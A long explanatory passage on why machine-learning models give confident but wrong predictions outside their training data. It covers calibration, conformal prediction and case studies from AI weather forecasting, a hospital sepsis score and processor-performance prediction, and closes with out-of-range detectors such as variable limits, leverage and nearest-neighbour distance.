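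Developers can also set a threshold and have the system abstain whenever confidence falls below it. This removes low-confidence cases, but an input far from the training data may get higher confidence than anything in the test set. The threshold does poorly even on ordinary pictures. A threshold that accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 network's own test photographs also accepts 78% of the house numbers and 82% of the noise.

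Combining the two methods adds nothing when there are only two classes. Dividing by T lowers every confidence score but leaves their order unchanged. If the threshold is reset to accept the same share of familiar inputs, it will therefore accept the same unfamiliar inputs as before.

### How other kinds of model behave

Hein and colleagues contrasted ReLU networks with an older design, the radial-basis network. Its scores depend on how close an input is to each training example:

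f_k(x) = a_k1 · exp(−γ‖x − x₁‖²) + … + a_kN · exp(−γ‖x − x_N‖²)

Here ‖x − x₁‖ is the distance from the new input to the first training example, γ sets how fast an example's influence fades with distance, and the a's are weights learned in training. Far from all the examples, every term is almost zero. The scores are then almost zero too, so softmax gives each class a probability of about 1/K.

A second theorem in the same paper gives a distance at which this happens. If r is the distance to the nearest training example, and A measures the total difference between the weights of any two classes, every probability is within ε of 1/K whenever r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε)). With two classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, an input 2.5 units from the nearest example gets a probability between 49% and 51% for each class. In 2018 the researchers said that proving a similar result for a class of neural networks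 was a very important open problem.

Decision trees have no slopes. A tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts the average of the training cases with the same answers. If the estate agent replaced her formula with a tree whose last question was "larger than 110 square metres?", it would price a villa of 400 or even 4,000 square metres like her largest flats. Intervals computed from the same groups of cases would also stay the same, so a tree's stated uncertainty doesn't grow beyond the edge of the data.

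A Gaussian process treats the unknown relation between inputs and outcome as a random curve and uses the data to narrow down the possibilities. Its user must choose a kernel, a function that sets how strongly the outcomes at two inputs are correlated based on the distance between them. With the most common kernels, this correlation fades to zero as the distance grows. Far from the data, the prediction therefore returns to the prior mean, the average assumed before seeing any data, and the interval widens to the prior's full spread. The villa would get the price of an average flat, but the wide interval would show the user that this price is unreliable.

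How soon the interval widens depends on the kernel. One popular choice is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance and ℓ is a length the modeller picks or estimates. For a flat 30 square metres larger than any in the records, a length of 10 gives a correlation of 0.01 with the largest recorded flat, so the interval is almost as wide as it would be with no records. With a length of 50, the correlation is 0.84 and the interval stays fairly narrow. Both lengths may fit the recorded sales about equally well.

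An ensemble is a group of models, usually networks trained from different random starting points. The spread of their predictions serves as a measure of uncertainty, but it is useful only if the models disagree where they are wrong. The OECD's aldehyde example, in which toxicity changes pattern above ten carbon atoms, shows how this can fail. Ten straight lines, each fitted to a random half of the data on smaller molecules, would give nearly the same wrong prediction at twelve carbons.

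Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, compared 12 ways of producing intervals on seven engineering datasets. In their severest test they held back a whole set of conditions, such as concrete older than any specimen used in training, air temperatures above the power plant's training records, or a new type of fault in jet engines. Each method aimed for 95% intervals. The figure to watch is the hit rate, the share of intervals that contain the true value. (Statisticians call it coverage, but it has nothing to do with the share of inputs a system answers.)

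Eleven of the 12 methods always gave an interval, and their average hit rates in this test were between 40% and 75%. The study found no systematic difference in how the methods ranked. The intervals from trees stopped changing beyond the training range. The ensembles' spread increased with the errors but was too small overall. Gaussian processes sometimes reached a 100% hit rate, with intervals twice as wide as the range of outcomes. Changing the kernel moved their hit rate by up to 47 percentage points in either direction.

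Lawal and colleagues tuned every method using only data from the training conditions, as a developer would have to before deploying a model. Improvements on that data predicted improvements under mild shift, but under severe shift the correlation was only 0.04. A developer who picks the kernel or network with the best intervals on their own data therefore learns almost nothing about how those intervals will perform far outside it.

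### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction gives any model's predictions intervals that contain the true value at a proven rate. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed it in the 1990s. Its simplest form, split conformal prediction, needs a separate set of cases not used to fit the model.

Suppose the estate agent has 99 further sales. She runs her formula on each, records how far the predicted price is from the sale price, and sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest. The 90th is 24,000 euros. She then attaches a margin of plus or minus 24,000 euros to every price she predicts and claims that nine in ten of these intervals will contain the sale price.

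The next flat's error brings the total to 100. If that flat comes from the same mix as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the errors are ranked by size, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the formula is bad or the errors don't follow a bell curve, though a bad formula gives wide intervals. But it does require exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally probable. If the next property is a villa from a different market, its error may well be the largest, yet the method still gives an interval of plus or minus 24,000 euros.

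The guarantee is also an average over all kinds of flat, so it can hide poor results for a rare kind, as the plant app's accuracy figure can.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measured what happens when exchangeability fails. They used a linear model and 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections to build prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Across 5,000 random splits of the data, the intervals contained it 90.2% of the time on average. When they drew test cases from the same data but favoured some frequencies and wing measurements over others, the average fell to 82.2%.

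Their remedy is to reweight the errors. Suppose 90 of the agent's 99 sales were small flats and 9 were large, but half of next year's sales will be large. The ratio of large to small flats will be ten times what it was, so she gives each error on a large flat ten times the weight of an error on a small one when she looks for the 90% point. If the formula is worse on large flats, that point moves up and the intervals widen, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains. On the wing data, reweighting brought the hit rate back to 90.8%.

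Reweighting reduces the effective sample size, which a standard formula gives as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. With 90 weights of 1 and 9 weights of 10, this is 180² / 990, or about 33. The 99 sales are then about as informative as 33 equally weighted ones, because nine of them carry half the total weight. Accordingly, Tibshirani and colleagues found that the hit rate varied more from one split to the next than it had without any shift.

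The method also needs information that users often lack. Tibshirani and colleagues reached 90.8% by giving it the true weights, which they knew because they had created the shift themselves. In practice, users have to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become, which takes many new inputs but not their outcomes. The relation between inputs and outcomes must also stay the same, so reweighting doesn't help when the metro station closes. Finally, the old data must contain some cases of every kind that will turn up. If the agent had sold no large flats, there would be no errors for them to count more heavily.

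Researchers are still working on these weak points. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes reweighting as the standard tool for such shifts and derives limits on how far the hit rate can fall for a particular calibration set, rather than on average over many. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) warns that reweighting "can fail dramatically" when the weights have no upper limit or have to be estimated. It proposes capping the weights and aiming for a hit rate slightly above the one the user wants.

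A reweighted interval can become infinitely wide when too few old cases resemble the new one. The new case's error is unknown, so the method treats it as unlimited and assigns it the new case's own weight. For a large flat in the agent's example, that weight is 10 out of a total of 190, or 5.3%. A 95% interval may miss only 5% of cases, which is less than this weight, so it has no finite limits. The agent can still get a finite 90% interval, because it may miss 10%.

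Lawal and colleagues count an infinite interval as an abstention. In their benchmark, conformal methods had hit rates of at least 94.6% on every dataset without shift. Under severe shift, the reweighted method abstained on 85% of cases on average, and on 98% in the datasets where the test conditions lay beyond the training range. Abstaining was mostly right, because the old data contained little relevant information. The few remaining predictions were still not always safe; for old concrete, only 67% of the finite intervals contained the true strength. Supplying exact weights did not reduce the abstentions, which came from small effective samples.

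### Training a network to be less confident

Developers can also change how they train the classifier. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and trained the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes on them. They made these images from random pixels or the shuffled pixels of real photographs, then blurred them and restored the contrast. In a stricter version, they first searched for the changes to each noise image that would make the network as confident as possible, altering each pixel's brightness by at most 0.3. They then trained the network on the altered images.

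The average confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks in their top class was as follows:

| Pictures | Ordinary training | Training on noise | Training on altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test photographs of the ten classes | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100, with other classes | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
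| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

Neither version made the network noticeably worse at its original task. Both greatly lowered its confidence on noise and house numbers but made no real difference on photographs of other objects or of classrooms. The plant app's orchid is more like those photographs, because it looks much more like a European flower than like noise. The theorem still holds for these networks. Training on altered noise raised the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3, so the network still becomes highly confident, but further from its data.

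Adding a "none of these" class and training it on unrelated pictures lets softmax assign probability to that class when no other fits. In an ordinary ReLU network, though, every class's score grows linearly far from the training data, so the new class may or may not have the highest score there. Rashid and colleagues fixed this by computing the extra score from the squares of the network's last internal values, with weights that must be positive. If the leading ordinary score is 2t at distance t and the extra score is 0.1t², the ordinary class leads until t = 20, after which "none of these" leads by a growing margin. Rashid and colleagues proved that, far from the training data, this design prevents any original class from approaching 100% and, in ReLU networks, gives the extra class the highest score for almost every input. This answers much of the question that Hein and colleagues left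 open, although the confidence goes to an extra class instead of being spread evenly.

They tested it by setting each method's threshold to accept 95% of familiar pictures and measuring what share of other inputs also got through. On noise multiplied by 10,000, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network let through 100%, and the squared class let through none. A plain "none of these" class let through 20% on average over five runs, but the results varied widely. On networks trained on handwritten digits, the plain class let through 99.9% of test inputs when they moved away in random directions. Outlier exposure, which trains a network to give equal probabilities to all classes on unrelated pictures, failed completely on the CIFAR-10 version of this test.

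On more realistic collections of other pictures, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network let through 51.1% of them, outlier exposure 11.7%, the plain extra class 5.7% and the squared one 6.0%. Squaring made no difference here, and most of the gain came from the separate class and the 300,000 unrelated pictures used to train it. For a network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the squared class still missed about a quarter of the foreign pictures.

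Methods still often use noise. In *Gradual Uncertainty Refinement via Noise-Driven Curriculum*, Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026) leave the trained network unchanged and add a second model that learns from noise when to report uncertainty. They report about 77% for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Their method is closer to adding a separate detector than to changing the network's own confidence.

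A team at KAIST, a South Korean university, trains networks on noise before training them on real data. Their paper, "Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration", appeared online in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 9 April 2026, according to KAIST's press release *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”*. In a preprint of the work, *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, Cheon and Paik (2024) observe that a network with the usual random starting weights gives some classes high probabilities before it has learned anything. They first train it on random pixels with random labels, drawn afresh at every step. Since there is no pattern to learn, the network does best by giving each of ten classes a probability of about 10%. They then train the same network on real pictures.

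Cheon and Paik tested this on networks of two to six layers, trained on 500 to 32,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Average confidence exceeded accuracy in networks trained without the warm-up, but across ten networks trained with it, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The warmed-up networks were also less confident on pictures of house numbers, so a simple confidence threshold separated those pictures from CIFAR-10 better than it did without the warm-up. The benefit was largest for deep networks trained on little data, where overconfidence is usually worst.

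According to the press release, the method is expected to apply to the initialization of nearly all deep learning models. But in the preprint, Cheon and Paik acknowledge that they used relatively simple tasks and small networks, and had not validated the method in real applications. They describe random initialization as an underlying cause of overconfidence, and their comparison supports this for pictures of ordinary brightness. Random initialization can't be the whole explanation, because the ReLU theorem depends only on the trained network's straight-line pieces, which remain after a warm-up.

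## Silent failures in weather, hospital and molecular prediction

A network that is too confident about house numbers does little harm, but weather services and hospitals act on the predictions of their models. Researchers have checked several of these models on cases outside their tested range. For each model, it helps to know what it had been tested on, what cases it was later given, how large the error was, whether the output showed any sign of trouble, and how people discovered the error.

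A model's output doesn't always show when a prediction is poor. A model that gives probabilities or a spread of possible outcomes can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction, and a single number includes no measure of uncertainty.

### A forecaster trained without strong cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately created an out-of-range case. They used FourCastNet, a neural network that takes the state of the global atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. It makes a five-day forecast by running repeatedly on its own output. Its training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and covered 1979 to 2015.

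The researchers removed every snapshot in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, so this removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For a control set, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong cyclones. They trained five networks on each set and tested them on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, which in ERA5 corresponds to a pressure below 970 hPa. Each network forecast every storm from 51 slightly different initial conditions, giving 255 forecasts per storm for each training set.

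Networks trained without strong cyclones passed the usual tests. They did as well as fully trained networks on global weather, weak cyclones and even the paths of the strongest cyclones, but they failed to predict how intense those cyclones would become. In 2023, the winds of Hurricane Lee rose by 85 miles per hour within 24 hours. Almost all forecasts from the fully trained networks showed Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first, and none showed its pressure below 980 hPa in five days, so anyone relying on them would have prepared for a Category 3 storm.

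The results were the same for the other cyclones. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken towards the pressures they were trained on.

Sun and colleagues describe the model as "giving no signal that its forecast is inaccurate". For Lee, all 255 runs predicted a storm that was far too weak, so their spread gave no warning. A check against physics would not have exposed the error either. In a real cyclone, the winds above the lowest layer of air roughly balance the pressure differences that drive them. The forecasts broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre, but forecasts from the fully trained networks broke it about as badly while predicting intensity much better.

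A limit on pressure would also have failed to flag these storms, because the researchers had left winter storms from outside the tropics in the training data, and those often have pressures below 988 hPa. The winter storms didn't help the networks forecast tropical cyclones, which form through a different process, but strong cyclones from another ocean did. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms only from the western Pacific, or only from the North Atlantic, the networks forecast intensification for every storm tested in that ocean, and many of the forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, these networks did about as well as the fully trained ones. Their performance depended on whether the training data included storms that work in the same way, which can't be determined from a map or a pressure reading.

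The researchers noticed the failure because they had designed the test and knew the true pressures. They tested only one model, chosen partly because it takes little computing power to train. They call extending the finding to other models speculation, although other AI forecasters learn in much the same way.

### Weather that breaks records

Weather can fall outside an archive even when no storms have been removed from it. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) identified the record high and low temperatures and the record wind speed in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017 for each land grid cell and calendar month. In 2020, there were 162,751 heat, 32,991 cold and 53,345 wind values that broke these records, counting each cell and time separately. The researchers used these cases to compare three AI models, GraphCast,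 Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, a single high-resolution forecast that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) computes from physical equations.

Over all land and all dates in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking events alone, HRES did better at almost every forecast length, with the widest gap for short forecasts. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated the temperatures of heat records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. The models also tended to miss the same events, so comparing their forecasts would often have given false reassurance.

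Each of these models outputs one temperature for each place and time, so a forecast of 39 degrees made the day before the temperature reaches 42 looks like any other forecast of 39 degrees.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation. They expected newer AI models, which output many possible outcomes instead of one, to have similar trouble because those models learn from the same archive. In October 2026, researchers who tested newer models disputed the conclusion in two preprints.

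Part of the dispute concerns what a single forecast means. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be either 36 or 42 degrees, with equal probability, and the local record is 40. A model trained to minimise squared error should forecast the average, 39, because that gives the smallest expected squared error. On days that reach 42 and break the record, this forecast is three degrees too low, even though it was the best one possible by that measure. A forecaster who always predicted 42 would be exactly right on those days and six degrees too high on the rest. The underprediction also grows with the margin by which the record is broken, because selecting the most extreme outcomes selects the days when the temperature most exceeded its expected value.

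Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem, so as a check they selected cases in which both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record, instead of cases in which a record occurred. HRES still came out ahead. But their critics are right that a forecast of the average is different from a forecast of a single physically possible future. The forecast of 39 is a good estimate of the average, but it doesn't show the 50% chance of a record.

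### Forecasts that can express doubt

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared ensemble forecasts of heat over land in 2022, at lead times from 12 hours to five days. They used two AI models, WeatherNext 2 (64 forecasts at a time) and WeatherGen (56), and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50, both with and without a standard statistical correction for its past errors.

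The table shows the results for record heat. The middle column gives the share of records that were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble. The last column gives the number of records that occurred divided by the number forecast three days ahead, so 1 is ideal and higher values mean the ensemble predicted too few.

| Ensemble | Records above every forecast | Records that occurred per record forecast |
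|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | about 0.97 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 |

On 19 July 2022, London broke its July heat record. The physics ensemble's forecasts converged as the day approached, but all 50 were too low both 36 and 12 hours ahead. The AI models still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the true value. Physics-based ensembles like this one are known to spread too little near the ground, so its stated uncertainty was wrong even though its equations aren't limited to a training range.

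The result depends partly on which dataset the forecasts are scored against. Wessel and colleagues first scored the 2022 forecasts against the analysis that ECMWF uses to start its own forecasts, which contains 795,818 heat records. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. Against ERA5, the two AI models lost most of their lead over the physics ensemble and fell behind on some measures. Against 5,778 weather stations, they led again, and the errors in their predicted probabilities of a record were 7% to 19% smaller than the physics ensemble's. But about half of the station records were still hotter than every AI forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. Some of these misses may arise because a station measures one spot, while a forecast covers a grid cell about 28 kilometres across.

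A second weakness is that the records were measured against a baseline of 1979 to 2017. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) reports that the WeatherNext 2 version behind the 2022 forecasts had trained on data through 2021, so some of its "records" may have fallen inside its training range. Van Velthoven and colleagues moved the baseline to 2021, then raised the threshold to temperatures and winds well beyond the old record. They compared four AI ensembles with the physics ensemble on a coarse grid. The AI models' advantage grew as heat records became more extreme, partly because the physics ensemble forecast too many of the most extreme ones, but it shrank for wind. Some of the gains also came mainly from fewer false alarms, which is useful but doesn't mean the AI models caught more records.

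How a score weighs false alarms against misses can decide which model wins. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who include the lead author of the study that favoured physics, tested single forecasts under several scores. Suppose the record is again 40 degrees. If a model forecasts 39 and the day reaches 41, the penalty under a score that counts only record days is 4, the squared error. If the model forecasts 41 and the day reaches 39, the penalty is zero because no record occurred. Another score in the paper, designed to count both mistakes, gives a penalty of 1 for the miss and 3 for the false alarm. The AI models mostly missed records and HRES mostly raised false alarms, so HRES tended to win under the first score and the AI models generally did better under weighted scores.

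Biegert and colleagues traced the differences mainly to miscalibration, meaning that the AI forecasts were shifted but still separated more likely records from less likely ones. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) supports this. After all the models were recalibrated in the same way, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including at record thresholds.

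Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers and concluded, on narrow evidence, that physics-based models still do better on record-breaking events. Their formal review excluded preprints, so it does not consider the newest results on ensembles. Those results cast doubt on the idea that AI models generally fail to extrapolate to record heat, although Wessel and colleagues, who studied one variable in one year, say they have not ruled out such limits. The finding about single forecasts still holds in practice, so someone who receives only a single forecast value from an AI model will see fewer records predicted than occur.

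The same progress has not solved the problem of forecasting cyclone intensity. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on cyclones from 2025. For about 90% of the 41 storms they could score, FGN gave the true path a higher probability than the physics ensemble did. But it underestimated peak winds for much of the forecast, and the spread of its forecasts did not match its errors. FGN's training data included strong cyclones, so this test does not repeat the experiment in which Sun and colleagues removed them.

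### When extrapolation works

A rainfall model passed a test much like the one FourCastNet failed. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, which generates sequences of rainfall maps covering a storm from beginning to end. Its developers removed the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity from the training data, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave the model the initial rainfall of each removed storm and had it generate 32 versions, without giving it the real storm's duration or intensity. Many of the generated storms fell within the removed range, and they extended towards the longest and most intense of the removed storms.

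StormGen's task was easier than Lee's in one respect, because the developers steered the model towards an extreme type of storm that they had defined from the training data, whereas FourCastNet was given only the state of the atmosphere. StormGen had to produce plausible storms of the right size, which planners of flood defences need, but didn't have to forecast which storm would come.

GraphCast, one of the models that underestimated records in 2020, predicted the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that similar extremes from other regions may have helped, as strong storms from another ocean helped FourCastNet. Before the rain, however, a forecaster could not have told from GraphCast's output whether the prediction was right.

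### A sepsis score in other people's hospitals

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to a severe infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic sells electronic record systems to hospitals, and its software includes a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and can warn staff. Researchers usually rate such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

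Epic tested the model at three sites and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Outside researchers got lower figures when they compared its scores with patient outcomes elsewhere. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65. This means that, given a random patient with sepsis and a random patient without it, the first version of the model would give the patient with sepsis the higher score about 65% of the time, instead of the roughly 80% that Epic's figures imply.

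The average hides large differences between hospitals. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, published results for this version range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which matches the best of Epic's own results. A nurse sees the same kind of score at either hospital. The studies in the meta-analysis counted a score of 5, 6 or 8 as a warning, but a nurse who sees a 6 can't tell from it how well that score has predicted sepsis at that hospital.

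The sepsis score gives a patient's degree of risk but not how reliable that estimate is. A hospital can find the fault only by collecting outcomes, and even then it may not know the cause. Its mix of patients may differ from the one used to develop the model, or its researchers may have counted sepsis differently from the developer, in which case part of the gap in performance would come from the measurement.

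Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated it on 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. That is a clear improvement, and even the lowest figure is near the top of the range Epic reported for the first version. But performance still varied widely between institutions, and many warnings were false.

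A model can rank patients well by risk and still give many false warnings. In a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, 50 develop sepsis. A model flags 40 of them and 95 of the other 950. That is 80% of the cases and only 10% of the patients without sepsis, yet 95 of the 135 warnings are false. An equally good model gives a larger share of false warnings in a hospital where sepsis is rarer. The study advises hospitals to validate the model locally before relying on it.

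### Molecules and processors

Formulas that predict the toxicity of chemicals, such as the OECD's for aldehydes, are a simpler example of a model that cannot indicate when its predictions are unreliable. In the OECD's example of an ester with a reactive halogen atom, a formula fitted to milder compounds would still return a figure, but it would underestimate the ester's toxicity.

Unlike weather forecasters, chemists who know the mechanism can tell from a substance's structure that the formula doesn't apply, before anyone is exposed to it. This is harder with models trained on large collections of proteins, because people often can't identify the mechanism. Zhang and colleagues list predicting protein fitness (how well a protein variant performs) among the tasks where neural networks have failed to extrapolate.

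The most detailed measurements of a model that cannot signal its uncertainty come from computer engineering. In *XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction*, Sanad, Sikal and colleagues (2026) studied a network that predicts how many instructions per second a processor will complete, so that the system can set its speed and power. The network predicts each value from the previous five readings, taken a tenth of a second apart.

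They first tested the model in the usual way, by setting aside a random 30% of the data, and repeated this 50 times. The average error was 0.4%, and nine in ten errors were below 0.7%, but errors reached about 24% for some programs. Then they left out one program at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the missing one. The average error rose to 0.9%, and the worst errors reached about 26%.

A manager who saw only the averages would think the network was excellent in both tests. The random split also overstates the network's accuracy. Consecutive examples share four of their five readings, so many test cases have near-copies in the training data. Testing on a whole program left out of training is closer to what happens when a user installs new software.

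The network returned a single number whether its error was 0.4% or 26%, so software that relied on it had no signal for when to override the forecast. Sanad and colleagues also found that the worst cases had a different pattern of readings from the training data, although no single reading separated them from the good cases.

### How common silent failure is

*Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, an article published in *PLOS Biology* in 2026, treats the pattern as general in its field. Geekweek's *Złudzenie inteligencji. Modele AI nie radzą sobie w prawdziwym świecie*, a Polish news report on the article, quotes Thomas O'Shea-Wheller of the University of Exeter, who argues that benchmark scores do not reliably show what a model can do. He says a model trained to recognise cats in stock photographs will do well on other stock photographs, but that this doesn't carry over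 to finding cats in the wild. Katie Murray, an ecologist, adds that a system for identifying wildlife may work badly and still seem very confident in its conclusions. O'Shea-Wheller also warns that people sometimes notice a failure only after considerable damage.

These are experts' judgements about a field, and "crisis" is a strong word when the news account gives no measured rate for the pattern. The measured evidence is more mixed. In the review of Epic's tools, which covered similar hospitals, the sepsis model's pooled AUROC was far below the developer's range, but a model that predicts unplanned readmissions scored 0.70 across five studies, close to the 0.73 Epic had reported from one site.

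Silent failures are best documented in weather research, because the outcome of every forecast becomes known within days and the archives are public. Averages can still hide them. Messori and colleagues describe a study of forecasts made more than two weeks ahead for the western United States. In that study, learned models beat physics-based ones on average but made most of their worst forecasts during cold waves, which the physics-based models predicted reasonably well.

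Hospitals have no such routine. According to the study of Epic's second version, health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients. If a model fails in one of those hospitals, nobody there has the figures to show it, so nobody reviews the failure.

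## How software can tell that an input is outside the range

A hospital without outcome data can still compare each new patient with the patients used to measure the model's error. Software called a detector compares the input, and sometimes the model's internal calculations, with a reference set of known cases. If the resulting score passes a threshold, the software can flag the prediction as out of range before anyone acts on it.

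Most published detectors use the training data as the reference set. But the validated range depends on the test cases, so an estate agent who tested her formula only on flats of 50 to 80 square metres should use those flats as the reference set. If she uses her training records instead, the detector will accept every size in them.

### Limits on each variable

The simplest detector stores the smallest and largest values of each variable in the reference set and flags any input outside those limits. CIMtools, a software package for predicting the properties of chemicals and reactions, calls this check "box", because the limits on three variables form a box. The package also has a similar check for categories, which stores the types of reaction in the training data and rejects reactions of any other type.

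The check returns yes or no, and it can also report which variable is out of range and by how much, such as a floor area of 400 where the limit is 120. It would flag Columbia's foam by its diameter, or a patient's weight that a clerk had entered in grams.

Checking each variable against its own minimum and maximum misses new combinations, such as a six-room flat of 35 square metres, and the problem grows with the number of variables. Suppose the known cases fill a ball that just touches every side of the box formed by these limits. The ball takes up 79% of the box with two variables, 52% with three and 0.25% with ten, so almost all of the ten-variable box contains no known cases. Data errors can also weaken the check. A single flat entered as 1,200 square metres instead of 120 raises the upper limit for every later input.

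### Leverage and the straight line

Leverage measures how far an input lies from the centre of the training data, allowing for how widely the data spread in each direction. Its formula is h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, where x is the new case and X is the table of training cases, one per row. Each row also contains a constant 1 for the intercept. The CIMtools documentation gives the usual warning level as 3p/n, where n is the number of training cases and p is the number of variables plus one. The leverages of the training cases always add up to p, so the warning level is three times their average.

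Suppose someone fits a straight line to ten points at x = 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Their mean is 5.5, and their squared distances from the mean add up to 82.5, so the formula becomes:

h = 1/10 + (x − 5.5)²/82.5

With p = 2 and n = 10, the warning level is 0.6. The last column of the table compares the width of the line's 95% prediction interval with its width at the centre.

| x | Leverage | Above the warning level? | Relative width of the interval |
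|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.10 | no | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.35 | no | 1.1 |
| 12 | 0.61 | yes | 1.2 |
| 20 | 2.65 | yes | 1.8 |

At x = 20 the leverage, h, is 26 times its value at the centre, but the interval is only about 1.8 times as wide. The width is proportional to s·√(1 + h), where s is the typical scatter of the points around the line. The 1 accounts for the scatter of a single new observation, and h accounts for uncertainty about the line's height and slope. The formula does not account for the possibility that the relation stops being a straight line after x = 10.

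If the fitted line is y = 2x and s is 1, the prediction at x = 20 is 40, with an interval from 35.6 to 44.4. But if the outcome levels off at x = 10, the true value is about 20. Collecting more data of the same kind makes the interval more misleading. With a hundred measurements at each of the ten points, the interval at x = 20 would be only about 1% wider than at the centre. The leverage check still works, because the leverage and the warning level both fall to a hundredth of their earlier values.

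Leverage also detects some of the combinations that a box misses. Suppose floor area and number of rooms have a correlation of 0.9 across 400 sales. A flat two standard deviations above average in both has a leverage of 0.013, below the warning level of 0.0225. A flat two standard deviations below average in area and two above in rooms has a leverage of 0.20, nine times the warning level, although each value is still only two standard deviations from average.

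Leverage fails when the data have a gap in the middle. If the ten points were at 1 to 5 and 16 to 20, leverage would be lowest at the centre, 10.5, even though the nearest observation would be more than five units away.

### Distance to the nearest known cases

A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from the new input to the closest, or k-th closest, training case. The usual distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two cases' variables. By default, CIMtools calculates the same distance for every training case and sets the threshold at the average plus half a standard deviation. In the example with the hole, every point is 1 from its nearest neighbour, so the threshold is 1. The input at 10.5 is 5.5 from the nearest point, so the detector flags it.

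According to the package's documentation, the literature has no strict rules for setting this threshold. If the distances followed a bell curve, the default would flag about 31% of familiar cases.

The choice of units also affects the distance between inputs. If area is in square metres, a difference of three rooms counts the same as a difference of three square metres. Dividing each variable by its standard deviation solves this but gives irrelevant variables the same weight as important ones. With many variables, the irrelevant ones can hide a serious anomaly. Suppose an input has 10,000 independent variables, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two familiar inputs averages 20,000, with a standard deviation of about 283. A fault that moves one variable by five standard deviations adds only 25 on average.

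### A network's internal features

Detectors for photographs rarely compare pixels, because two photographs of a daisy from different angles have very different pixels. A trained network first reduces each picture to a list of numbers called features, which may be similar for both photographs. The network's last layer uses these features to compute a score for each class. ViT-B/16, a widely used image network, has 768 features.

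Developers can apply a nearest-neighbour check to the features or use the Mahalanobis distance, which works much like leverage but has a separate centre for each class. The software stores the average features μ_c of each class c and a matrix Σ that describes how features vary together within classes. For a new picture with features e, the score is the smallest value over all classes of:

(e − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e − μ_c)ᵀ

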